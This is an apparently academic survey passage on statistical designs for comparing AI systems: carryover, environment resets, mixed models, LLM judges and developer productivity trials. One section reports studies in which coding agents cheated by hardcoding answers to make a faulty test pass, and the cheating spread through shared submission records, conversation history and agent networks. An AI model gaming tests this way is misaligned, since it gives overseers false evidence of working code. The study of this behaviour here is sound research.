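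The treatment coefficients keep their usual interpretation as averages if the model has no random treatment slope and is otherwise correct. With a random treatment slope, they describe the effect for a unit with given random effects. If notes exist mainly in code bases that suit A especially well, A's average advantage where notes exist is larger than these coefficients indicate. Random treatment slopes were harmless in the crossover theorem, but its proof requires that earlier treatments do not change the covariates.

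To estimate the coefficients with standard software, Qian and colleagues also assume that a new covariate is independent of the unit's random effects, given everything recorded up to the previous outcome. Unrecorded traits may therefore influence the covariate only through earlier treatments, covariates and outcomes. The assumption holds automatically if the covariate is calculated from earlier treatments and outcomes alone. When it holds, the likelihood splits into one factor for how covariates and treatments arise and another for the outcomes. The first factor doesn't contain the coefficients, so the software can leave it out.

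In the simulations, the treatment effect for an average person was 1 + 0.3 × covariate. The table shows the results for the interaction coefficient, whose true value is 0.3.

| Covariate | People | Occasions per person | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous outcome plus noise | 30 | 10 | 0.002 | 90% |
| | 200 | 10 | −0.001 | 90% |
| Also depends directly on the person's own level | 30 | 10 | −0.043 | 73% |
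| | 200 | 10 | −0.046 | 36% |
| | 200 | 30 | −0.019 | 63% |

When the covariate violates the assumption, adding people makes the intervals narrower without reducing the bias, so coverage gets worse. Adding more occasions per person does reduce the bias.

Qian and colleagues also analysed HeartSteps, a six-week trial in which an app suggested physical activity to 37 sedentary adults. Five times a day, the app sent each available person a suggestion with probability 0.6. The outcome was the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. The mixed model estimated an initial effect of 0.415 that fell by 0.017 per day, and weighted and centred least squares gave 0.454 and 0.018. This agreement is only weak evidence that the choice of method rarely matters, because the trial found no clear differences between people in how they responded, and such differences are one reason the two methods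 can disagree.

The extra assumption does not protect against a wrong mixed model, because the likelihood argument requires the outcome model to be correct. Qian and colleagues leave open whether analysts could use the randomisation to make mixed models more robust.

### Sequences fixed in advance

In an AB/BA experiment, the probability of A in period 2 is either 0 or 1 given the history, so X − p is always zero there and period 2 contributes nothing to a correctly centred analysis. Only the period 1 comparison is left, which agrees with Jiang and Ding's result about what two sequences can identify. Using p = ½ in period 2 doesn't help, because the notes would still be twice as common where B works, and the errors in g would no longer drop out.

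To use data from period 2, the evaluator must either add sequences or assume that there is no carryover and leave out any covariate that the first system may have changed. If the evaluator adds sequences and assigns each code base to AA, AB, BA or BB with equal probability, the probability of getting A in period 2 is one half whatever happened before. This is equivalent to a new coin toss in each period, even if a computer draws the whole sequence at the start, as long as the schedule itself doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. If only 10% of code bases keep the same system, the probabilities are still known, but a code base that keeps its system needs nine times the weight of one that switches.

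### The resulting condition

A wrong working model still gives a consistent estimate of the average immediate effect when earlier assignments change the context, if the premises below hold. These premises combine the results above, and none of the papers states the condition in exactly this form. The last premise concerns whether this effect answers the evaluator's question.

The experimenter must randomise in every period, with known probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 given the whole history. Shi and Dempsey (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects*, object that recorded probabilities can be wrong because of software errors or poor data collection, particularly when a learning algorithm adjusts them during the trial. The doubly robust estimator they propose needs a correct outcome model if the probabilities are wrong. Sometimes only one system may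 be available, for example during an outage. The analyst has to exclude these occasions, and the estimate then applies only to the rest.

The working model may use only facts recorded before the current assignment. Later records, such as how many files the system edited, are partly results of the assignment. Adjusting for them therefore causes the same problems as holding the notes fixed, even if they predict the outcome much better.

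The analysis must treat each unit's outcomes as uncorrelated when it estimates the effect, although the standard errors still need to allow for correlation. This can sacrifice some of the precision that was the main reason for comparing units with themselves. In the last simulation by Boruvka and colleagues, assuming correlation reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.07 to 0.06, but bias increased the root-mean-square error from 0.07 to 0.09. A safer way to gain precision is to include a unit's earlier outcomes in g. *Efficient and Globally Robust Causal Excursion Effect Estimation* (Cheng, Bell and Qian, 2023) goes further by using flexible outcome models and weights that favour less noisy occasions. In a trial of an app for reducing drinking, its estimators were up to 2.15 times as efficient as standard ones, so at best they needed less than half the data for the same precision.

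Although g may be wrong, the model for the treatment effect must be right if the analyst wants to know how the effect varies with context. For this purpose only, the analyst again needs the kind of modelling assumption that randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary. A single coefficient with a constant p̃ still approaches the average effect, even if the effect differs between periods and contexts. If the analyst fits a straight line to an effect that varies along a curve, the result is the best straight-line approximation, and Boruvka and colleagues show that this approximation depends on the choice of p̃.

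One unit's assignment must not affect another unit's outcome. This is doubtful when several agents edit the same files or when users exchange tips. Cheng and colleagues exclude such cases from their method. An evaluator could treat everyone who shares the files as one unit, but would then have fewer units.

Finally, the evaluator must want an average over the histories that the experiment produced. In the variation where A's advantage is 30 points with notes and 10 without, the excursion effect in period 2 is 22 points after a coin toss, but it would be 26 if every code base had begun with A and 18 if every one had begun with B. Cheng and colleagues defend such an average by arguing that trial designers usually choose assignment rules close to what they could use in practice, and that a positive effect shows that giving the treatment more often would improve the immediate outcome. This argument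 is convincing for phone reminders, which an app will keep sending some of the time, but less so for a company that will adopt one of two systems, since it won't keep choosing between them by coin toss. Such a company also needs to know the delayed effects.

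## Comparing AI systems that start fresh on every task

In the code-base examples, a misspecified regression can mislead because one system changes the code the next one starts with. An evaluator can prevent this by restoring the same starting state before every run, which often means reloading the model's weights, clearing its memory and rebuilding its machine from a saved image.

If the reset is complete and the task is the unit, the crossover theorem's premise of no carryover holds by construction. The order of the runs matters only if something outside the reset changes over time, such as the servers hosting a company's model. Running the systems in random order protects against such changes.

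### What a reset has to restore

| What an earlier run or the passage of time can change | How to restore it |
|---|---|
| The system: weights, settings, instructions | Fix the version and settings |
| Its memory: conversation history, stored notes | Start a new session from an empty or saved memory |
| The machine: files, installed software, running processes | Discard the machine and start from a clean image |
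| Outside services: databases, accounts, passwords | Give each run its own copy, or restore the service and check it |
| Unfinished operations | Wait until they end, or cancel them and confirm the cancellation |

*MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a Mac desktop, runs each task in a new container (an isolated software environment), where a virtual machine starts from a shared base image. After scoring, the evaluation software deletes the container, along with every change the agent made.

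Partial resets are easy to overlook. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared instructions for AI agents on scientific tasks. Its cloud provider sometimes reused a container and cleared only the working directory, so installed packages and temporary files stayed. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, and the team couldn't tell which runs had shared a container because nobody had logged container IDs. The team found no sign that any agent had read another run's results. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, had to discard its first results after an audit because the runs had not been isolated from the benchmark's own files.

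Clearing an agent's files does not give it a fresh start if data from an earlier run remains elsewhere. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed sequences of tool calls in pairs of runs. The first run asked a small local service to store a value, and the second began with a fresh copy of its task but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the first run's value arrived late and changed the second run's score. This happened in every pair where storing the value was delayed. It never happened when they gave each run separate storage, or when they waited for the first operation to finish, restored the service and checked its value. They chose the delays, so the experiment shows how a value can carry over but not how often this happens in practice.

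A review of the public documentation for ten agent benchmarks found that eight specify what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give explicit evidence that evaluators can count the runs as separate observations. None fully explains how it handles operations still running when the agent stops, although the question does not arise for two benchmarks.

### Testing a reset

An evaluator can test a reset with a small crossover experiment in which the system stays the same and the machine's history is the treatment. System A attempts each task twice, once on a newly built machine and once on a machine that the evaluator has reset immediately after B used it for the same task. A coin toss decides which run comes first, so any steady drift over time cancels. If the reset works, both runs have the same average score. Swapping the roles of A and B tests whether A leaves anything behind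 for B. This test applies the AB/BA analysis to machines and does not come from a published protocol.

Suppose that repeated runs of a system on the same task vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 200 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of √(2 × 225/200), or 1.5 points. The experiment would have 80% power to detect a leftover effect of 4.2 points, but it would often miss one of 2 points. Comparing the machine's files and running processes with the saved image is therefore also worthwhile.

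*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a simpler comparison of a model with itself to check how noisy the measurements are. Forty versions of two small open models answered the same questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. But when the same unmodified model ran on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who ran all of system A's tasks on one server instance and all of system B's on another could mistake such a gap for a difference between the systems.

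### When every system runs every task

G-computation has nothing to correct if both systems attempt every task. The derivation takes one step from the formula for a randomised comparison:

Δ̂ = Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B) + [M(A, all) − M(A, arm)] − [M(B, all) − M(B, arm)]

Here M(A, arm) is the average prediction under A over the tasks that A attempted, and M(A, all) is the same average over all tasks. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) also presents the estimate as a raw difference plus a correction. It covers experiments in which each unit receives one treatment, so it does not include the following conclusion.

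If A attempted every task, "arm" and "all" refer to the same tasks. If the covariates, such as a difficulty rating or a subject label, also have the same values in all runs of a task, the two averages contain the same predictions. Both brackets are then exactly zero, and the estimate is the average of A's score minus B's score on the same task. This holds for any working model whose residuals sum to zero under each system, including the linear mixed models covered by the crossover theorem.

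A very wrong model therefore does no harm, even in a small experiment, because there is no correction for it to distort. Adjusting for a difficulty rating adds no precision either, even with a perfect model, because subtracting B's score from A's already removes everything that a task contributes equally to both scores.

Repeated runs don't change this, provided each system attempts every task the same number of times. That number can differ between systems, so A may have five runs per task and B three. But if A has extra runs only on the hard tasks, those tasks count too heavily in its average, and the brackets are no longer zero.

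The correction can also differ from zero if a covariate takes different values in the two runs. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) adjusts comparisons for the validation loss a third of the way through training, a measure of how well a model is doing at that point. Like the number of files a system edits, this loss depends partly on which model is used, so adjusting for it can remove part of a real difference between the models.

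G-computation can still help if the evaluator wants to compare the systems on a larger pool of tasks whose difficulty is recorded. Suppose one extra level of difficulty lowers A's score by 10 points and B's by 15, and the pool is on average 0.2 levels harder than the tasks in the experiment. A's predicted advantage is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 point larger in the pool than in the experiment. A wrong model is again harmless in large samples if the experiment used a random sample of the pool, but the model has to be right if someone picked the tasks by hand.

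### One run per task

Sometimes only one system can attempt a task, for example when a customer's request needs a single answer or a repair to a live service can't be undone. The evaluator can then assign each task to one system at random. This is no longer a crossover experiment, but the earlier argument for one treatment per unit applies, and G-computation becomes useful again.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, and scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, or a variance of 900. A difficulty score from earlier systems explains half of this variance, or 450, and has the same slope for A and B. Other task features that affect both systems equally account for 225, and variation between runs accounts for the remaining 225. If each system gets a different 100 tasks, the raw difference has a standard error of √(900/100 + 900/100), or 4.2 points. As Arbour and colleagues explain, adjusting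 for a covariate multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the covariate's correlation with the outcome. Here ρ² is one half, so the standard error falls to 3.0 points. Without the difficulty score, the evaluator would need 400 tasks for the same precision.

| Design | Runs | Standard error, raw | Standard error, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one system on each | 200 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
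| 100 tasks, both systems on each | 200 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 200 tasks, both systems on each | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The middle row uses the same number of runs as the first but is more precise, as it will be whenever the two systems' scores on a task remain positively correlated after accounting for difficulty. If runs are expensive but repeatable, giving fewer tasks to both systems is therefore usually better than splitting a larger set between them.

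Explaining half the variance is also optimistic by the standards of other fields. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which adjustment reduced the variance by a median of about 25%. In a comparison of 50 medical trials, the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes/no outcomes.

Regression limits the damage from a poor difficulty score because it estimates how much weight to give it. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to predict the outcome on each task, then subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome without fitting a slope. If predictions and outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, this raises the variance by 40%. A regression would use a slope of 0.3 and lower the variance by 9%.

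Random assignment also lets an evaluator test several parts of one system at once. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), an agent's written lessons are divided into blocks, and a coin toss decides whether the agent sees each block on a given practice task. Comparing scores with and without a block on the same task gives an unbiased estimate of its average effect, even if blocks influence one another. For example, if a block adds 10 points only when another block is also shown, its average effect is 5 points, because the other block is shown half the time. The paper computes the estimates with a regression that ignores such interactions and shrinks the effects towards zero to reduce noise, so they are not exactly unbiased.

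Another option is to run one system on all tasks and the alternatives on only some. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes this for a company that already has people and an agent working together. One random draw decides whether a task is also given to a person alone, and a second decides whether it is also given to the agent alone. The company can vary the probabilities by task to spend its budget where repetitions are most informative, but it must keep them above zero. As with the router, the analysis must use weights to account for unequal probabilities if a wrong model is to remain harmless.

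### Current practice and the cost of a wrong model

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the basic analysis for two models that answer the same questions. The analyst treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. This analysis has no outcome model to misspecify. The mean difference does not depend on the analyst's assumptions, but the standard error is wrong if the questions are not independent.

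Such dependence can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. One model's average score had a standard error of 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent, and 1.34 when they were clustered by passage. Miller also provides a clustered formula for differences between models. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, so even the example with 200 tasks may be too small.

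Mandujano Reyes extended this analysis to several language models with a linear mixed model. In the comparison of six small language models, adding an effect for each question to the existing effect for subject area reduced the standard error of a difference by about a sixth, because the simpler version treated differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject as noise. The estimated differences between the language models are the same in both versions, because all six share the question and subject effects, which cancel within each question. Here a wrong mixed model would distort the standard errors. For instance, they would be too small if one language model's advantage varied between subjects and the analyst wanted to generalise to new subjects.

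Comparing many models also raises the risk of false positives. Six models form 15 pairs, and Mandujano Reyes found significant differences in five pairs, three of which remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. In simulations of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two estimands that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's average success on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its average success on all similar questions. Suppose that, in the example where both systems attempt 200 tasks, A's advantage also varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard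 error is then 1.5 points for the average advantage on these 200 tasks and 2.1 points for the average over all similar tasks. Evaluators need several answers per question to separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also illustrates this, with 1,000 answers to each of 500 mathematics questions.

To estimate generalised accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic mixed model. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and obtained estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, adds that the statistical model must be well specified. Otherwise, both the estimate and its interval can be wrong, because no general result protects G-computation based on a logistic mixed model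 against misspecification.

The usual correction, which adds the average residual under each system, would remove the gain in precision along with the bias. With complete data, the corrected estimate is exactly the mean paired difference, because the two bracketed terms in the formula are zero whatever the predictions are. This result comes from the derivation above, not the NIST work. Any extra precision in such a comparison therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

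The statistical models are useful for other purposes. In the NIST data, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. An evaluator who needs a difficulty score for experiments with one run per task may therefore do better to use results from earlier systems than human ratings.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on a model. The software, from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian versions of these models. It is intended for evaluations in which a single task may cost hundreds of dollars, including those with fewer than 20 data points. It mainly uses partial pooling, which pulls each subject's estimate towards the average of all subjects, more strongly if the subject has little data.

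Suppose A leads by 4 points on average, its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5, and ten tasks in one subject give a raw difference with a standard error of 10. Partial pooling gives the raw difference a weight of 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. If B is 10 points better in this subject, the estimate averages 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4 = 1.2 points in A's favour. Such estimates are more accurate on average than raw differences when subjects vary like draws from the assumed bell curve, but for a subject that is an exception, the wrong assumption makes the estimate itself worse. The analyst also has to choose a prior distribution, which can matter with so few data. Luettgau and colleagues compare candidate models by how well they predict, which can identify the best candidate but does not show that it is right.

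### A wrong score

The theorem holds even if the analyst's model of how scores depend on tasks and systems is wrong, but it does not cover whether the scores measure success. If they do not, the estimate is an unbiased comparison of the systems' scores but not of their success.

One cause is scoring too early. In the replay experiment by Casheekar and Tangirala, all 200 operations, immediate or delayed, eventually succeeded, but scoring when the agent stopped recorded only 50 successes. A system that starts slow operations and stops without waiting for them would look worse than one that waits, even if both complete the task.

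Automated judges are a more common cause. Suppose a language model marks a correct answer as correct with probability q₁ and a wrong answer as wrong with probability q₀. If the true success rate is θ, the judged rate is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both systems, the difference between their judged rates is (q₁ + q₀ − 1) times the true difference. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides, but for this kind of judge only the constant part cancels.

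The direction of the difference between the systems can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 60%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, but it rejects 80% of A's wrong answers and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B sounds more confident. The judged rates of correct answers are then 69% for A and 74% for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When an automated judge graded the answers, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind (95% interval, 7.9 to 17.3 points behind). Judging more answers doesn't help because, as Frauen and colleagues point out, it only makes a biased estimate more precise.

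High agreement between the judge and people does not rule out false positives either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with numerical scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error becomes statistically significant.

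Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with a random sample of answers that people have also scored. For each system, the estimate is

average judge score − average of (judge score − human score) in the labelled sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this formula is unbiased however poor the judge is, if the answers people label are chosen at random. The formula has the same structure as the augmented estimator. The judge's score corresponds to the prediction from a misspecified working model, the human score to the outcome, and random selection for labelling to random assignment to a system. A biased judge therefore doesn't bias the estimate when its scores serve as predictions, but it can when they replace the human scores as outcomes.

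In the example, the judge's scores are on average 1 point too low for A and 14 points too high for B. Subtracting these errors restores the true rates of 70% and 60%, but in practice the errors have to be estimated. Suppose the judge alone scores 1,000 answers from each system, and both people and the judge score another 100 from each. If the samples are independent, the formulas of Chen and colleagues give a standard error of 6.4 points for the difference between A and B, only slightly less than the 6.7 points from the human labels alone. PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance, much as regression fits a slope to a difficulty score. This lowers the standard error to 5.6 points, which is still large enough that a true gap of 10 points would often not be significant.

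The labels have to cover answers from both systems. When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from one model's answers and applied them to both, the biology comparison became worse, with Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises caution with any estimate from a judge that poor.

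Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.2, and considers the effort worthwhile at about 0.4 or higher. The accompanying software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels.

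## Comparing AI systems and users that carry something over

Evaluators cannot reset a person, and resetting an agent that keeps a memory may erase what they want to study. When carryover is unavoidable, the right design depends on what carries the effect from one period to the next, because different carriers violate different assumptions of the crossover theorem.

### Conversation history and agent memory

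A language model does not retain earlier tasks by itself, so only the text and files that the surrounding software passes on carry over. When Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted psychological tests for language models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they had to supply the record of past moves at every turn.

This text can greatly change later behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected answer for that one input.

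In one of the experiments, agents solved two problems in the same conversation. During the first, some agents could open a file containing a teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted, while others found the file empty. The file was empty for everyone during the second problem, but 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat now cheated, compared with 32% of the others. With 84 conversations per group, a rough 95% interval for the 38-point difference is 24 to 52 points.

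In another experiment, a fresh agent took over for the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance with 168 agents per group. In this case, most of the carryover was in the conversation rather than the notes.

These experiments varied what an agent had seen, not which of two systems had worked first. They show that history affects later results, but an AB/BA comparison is biased only if the histories left by A and B have different effects. That difference is the carryover gap of Liu and Zhang.

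Starting every task with an empty conversation restores the assumption of no carryover. An evaluator who wants to keep the history can save the conversation and files, then start A and B from identical copies, which no drug trial can do. Neither system then has a better starting point, and the comparison gives the immediate effect after that particular history. It still needs repeated runs, because results can differ even from identical starting points. On one image-based memory task scored from 0 to 1, Haznitrama and colleagues ran the older Gemini 2.5 Pro three times and found a mean of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

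### A shared code base

A code base also passes one system's work on to the next, even if every conversation starts empty. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) studied this with teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. After one team worked on a software design task, a second team worked on the same task, either from scratch or with something the first team had produced. The outcome was the share of known design trade-offs that the second team discussed. The table shows three of the ten tasks, with 20 runs in each condition.

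| Task | From scratch | With the first team's code | With the first team's discussion | With an unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the rate of requests to a service | 3% | 37% | 59% | 39% |
| Controlling network congestion | 40% | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Managing software on a Kubernetes cluster | 48% | 33% | 26% | 47% |

On the last two tasks, inherited code narrowed the discussion, probably because the second team settled on the solution it inherited. On the first task, teams working from scratch nearly always chose the same standard solution without discussing alternatives. Any extra text made them consider more, and an unrelated document helped as much as the code did.

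The carryover changes sign between tasks, so an evaluator cannot estimate it on one set of tasks and subtract that estimate from the results on another. The outcome measures how widely the teams explored, not how good their software was, and Claude Sonnet 4 also did the scoring.

The simplest remedy is to give each system its own copy of the code base. This is impractical if the work is real and a company will keep only one version. In that case, the evaluator can instead randomise again before each task, treating everyone who works on the same code base as one unit.

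### Other agents

Agents working at the same time can also affect one another, which could violate the assumption that one unit's assignment does not change another unit's outcome. Resetting each agent between tasks does not prevent this if they all read a shared record.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone in Vaid's experiments. In teams that shared a record of submissions, it cheated in 94% of cases after a teammate's cheat appeared there as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and found the following rates of cheating, with 78 agents per cell:

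| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Which model looks better depends on what others have left in the record. When the record contains no accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheats 8 points less than gpt-5.6-terra, although this gap could be due to chance. When it contains one, gpt-4.1 cheats 28 points more. If half the records in an evaluation contain one accepted cheat and the rest contain none, gpt-4.1 cheats 10 points more on average, which is not the difference for either kind of record. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, so the record did not change its rate of cheating.

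Marking a cheat as rejected is not an adequate washout, because many agents that see it still cheat. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid does not settle whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop the spread.

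Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with planted records, because nobody randomised which neighbours would cheat. Some problems also lead to more cheating than others, which can make neighbours alike even if they do not influence each other. On one of the two problems in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

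To compare systems fairly in such a setting, an evaluator can give each team its own record and assign whole teams to a system. The team is then the unit of analysis, which makes the sample smaller. The network experiment involved 9,167 agents but only 12 networks, and Vaid acknowledges that it had little power to compare two ways of linking the agents (cheating rates of 26% and 34%).

The choice of estimand also matters here. Across ten comparisons, the estimated odds of cheating were 119 times as high after an accepted cheat as without one in a logistic mixed model, and 63 times as high in a meta-analysis. Differences between observed rates do not depend on the choice of model.

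### Users who learn or change habits

People carry over skills and habits, which an experimenter cannot erase. The experiment by Broccia and colleagues, in which students looked for flaws in software requirements, shows how much a washout can achieve.

The 34 participants were computer engineering students in Florence. They rated their own skill at inspecting requirements and at using language models, and the experimenters formed two groups of 17 with similar ratings. The paper describes this matching but doesn't mention random assignment. Without randomisation, groups with similar ratings could still differ systematically in unmeasured traits such as motivation.

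After a lesson, group 1 inspected 40 requirements for the game Arkanoid without ChatGPT, and group 2 inspected them with it. One week later, the groups swapped conditions and inspected 39 requirements for the game Snake. The Arkanoid document contained 21 flaws and the Snake document contained 19, such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. The main outcome was an F1 score, which is high if a student finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms.

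The team analysed this score with a Bayesian regression for outcomes between 0 and 1. The model had a random effect for each student and terms for ChatGPT, period and group. It also included the time a student took and the number of requirements for which the student used ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT can affect both, so holding them fixed removes part of the effect of access. The team did this to isolate what it calls the direct effect, but a company deciding whether to provide ChatGPT would need the total effect.

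The team predicted scores with and without ChatGPT, holding the other variables at representative values. G-computation would instead average the predictions over the actual students. Even that average would have no general guarantee against misspecification, because the regression resembles the logistic mixed model.

Scores were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, although the 95% intervals for the two conditions overlapped. ChatGPT had no clear effect on the time taken. Group 1 improved by about 12% between sessions, while group 2, which began with ChatGPT, improved by about 7%. The team regards this difference as a clear sign of carryover.

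In the AB/BA design, the treatment estimate is half the difference between the groups' gains. Group 1 switched to ChatGPT, so if the observed gains were 12 points in group 1 and 7 in group 2, ChatGPT would have raised scores by (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5 points. Those gains are hard to reconcile with ChatGPT lowering scores by 8 points, because group 2 should then have gained 16 points more than group 1, not 5 points less.

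The reported gains, however, are regression estimates rather than raw averages, obtained by varying period and group while holding all other factors constant. If ChatGPT is one of those factors, the regression must predict outcomes for students who had it in both sessions or in neither, and there were no such students. These are the AA and BB sequences, whose absence prevents any AB/BA experiment from separating carryover from a changing effect. The evidence for carryover therefore depends on the regression's assumptions.

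The overall improvement of more than 10% in the second session is also hard to interpret, because the students may have learned, or Snake may have been the easier document.

A week's washout can remove tiredness and the memory of particular answers, but not a method of inspection that a student has learned or a habit of asking ChatGPT first. A better design would randomise students to all four sequences and use both documents in both sessions. This design would need a larger class, because 34 students would leave only eight or nine per sequence.

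### Randomising each task

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, recruited 16 software developers, who completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for it. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer. Developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

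Each task was randomized separately, so tasks with and without AI followed the same mix of earlier assignments on average. Developers could therefore learn during the trial without biasing the comparison.

But developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin tosses and sometimes worked on several at once. Someone might leave all the tasks assigned to be done without AI until last, when the code was more familiar. If the tosses are independent, the difference in average times still estimates the effect of allowing AI on one task when the other tasks are assigned at random. This effect includes any rescheduling that the assignment causes, so adjusting for the order would remove part of it. This conclusion follows from the coin tosses and does not come from the paper.

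The working model was a regression for the logarithm of completion time that used the forecasts as a measure of difficulty. The stated estimand was the percentage change in average time, but converting a coefficient from such a regression directly into a percentage compares geometric means. If every task takes two hours without AI, and with AI half take one hour and half take four, the geometric mean is two hours in both conditions, but the ordinary average rises by 25%, from 2 to 2.5 hours. Poisson regression would estimate the ratio of ordinary averages in large samples even if the model were wrong.

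METR began a second experiment in August 2025 but later judged its results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial (95% interval, 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer).

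Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.

Withholding tasks before the toss changes which tasks the estimate covers, while dropping them afterwards can bias it. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours with or without AI, and the other half take two hours with AI but ten without it. AI then cuts the average time from 6 hours to 2, a saving of 67%. If developers withhold all the ten-hour tasks, the trial finds no saving, which is correct for the tasks they submitted. If they submit everything but abandon half of the ten-hour tasks when the toss rules out AI, the completed tasks without AI average 4.7 hours. The estimated saving is then 57%, which is too low for the submitted tasks. The outcomes of the abandoned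 tasks are missing, and the theorem does not rule out the bias this causes.

One alternative is to give everyone the same task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

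Each person used only one model, so no skill or habit could carry over from one to the other. Participants could not pick favourable tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the design cannot compare the models within the same person, and results from one task may not apply to others.

Fixing the task also hides one way in which users adapt, because AI can change which tasks people take on (METR, 2026). For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of some data that would not have been worth the time before. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR therefore asked how much more value people created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. If the system affects which tasks people choose, a trial has to randomise people for long enough for those choices to change, and then measure the value of everything they produce.

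### Silent version changes

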